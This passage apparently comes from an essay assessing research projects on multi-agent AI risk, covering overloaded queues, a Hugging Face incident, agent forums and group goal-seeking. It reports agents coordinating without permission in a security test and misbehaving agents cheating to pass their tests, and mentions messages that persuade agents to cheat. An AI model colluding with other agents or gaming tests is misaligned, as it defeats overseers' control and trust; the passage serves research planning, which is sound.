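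Work on overloaded systems is also clearly useful. The Schmidt Sciences agenda mentions circuit breakers, limits on agents' speed, and ways to keep agents from synchronizing. In Anthropic's overloaded queue, a researcher could add a random delay before each agent's next request and count how many jobs get through. Repeating the test with agents from several companies would show how much of the problem comes from the agents being copies of one another.

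Some of the most valuable projects need access that only companies can give. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders examine whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs. The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without practice at working under a coordinator, then give both the same replayed board. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in a UK AI Security Institute test, so the comparison should include models from more than one company.

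Some of this research could make agents more dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* reports that Lewis Hammond advised researchers to consider whether their work might backfire. Messages that reliably persuade agents to cheat would help an attacker, and they could also end up in later models' training data. A researcher can publish the measured effect and share the messages only with people who test models.

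### Projects that resemble past failures

Fitting a contagion curve to the Hugging Face incident would be a poor project because there was only one outbreak, and a model in which agents merely react to news can match the same two figures. Extra parameters would improve the fit without making the explanation more likely, as happened with the curves for predicting crashes.

A useful project on whether agent forums are fragile would pick something a forum has to do, such as delivering a correction to every agent that read a false report, and test whether the forum can still do it after the busiest accounts are removed. Another claim like the one about Moltbook, that a forum is fragile because a few accounts are very busy, would add little.

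Searching for phase transitions might or might not pay off. The Schmidt Sciences agenda names them as an area of particular interest, and a sharp threshold would be very useful if it concerned something designers control, such as the number of agents on a board. But simple models produce phase transitions easily, and the one in the Minority Game never helped anyone run a market. The funders seem aware that such results may not be useful in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes toy systems that don't involve advanced agents in realistic conditions, unless there is a credible way to extend the results to such agents. It also excludes projects that simply apply existing human systems, such as reputation scores, without addressing how agents differ from people. For example, an agent with a bad reputation might be replaced by a fresh copy.

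General theories of how groups of agents acquire goals are the hardest to judge. Anderson argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend towards more ambitious goals than individuals, partly because agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit help. This is plausible, but Anderson acknowledges that the Hugging Face agents give mixed evidence, since they kept to the modest aim of passing their tests. Without a clear definition of ambition, almost any future incident could seem to confirm the idea. It could become a good project if a researcher first defined ambition so that two independent readers could score it from the agents' records, and then said how large a difference between groups and single agents would support the idea.
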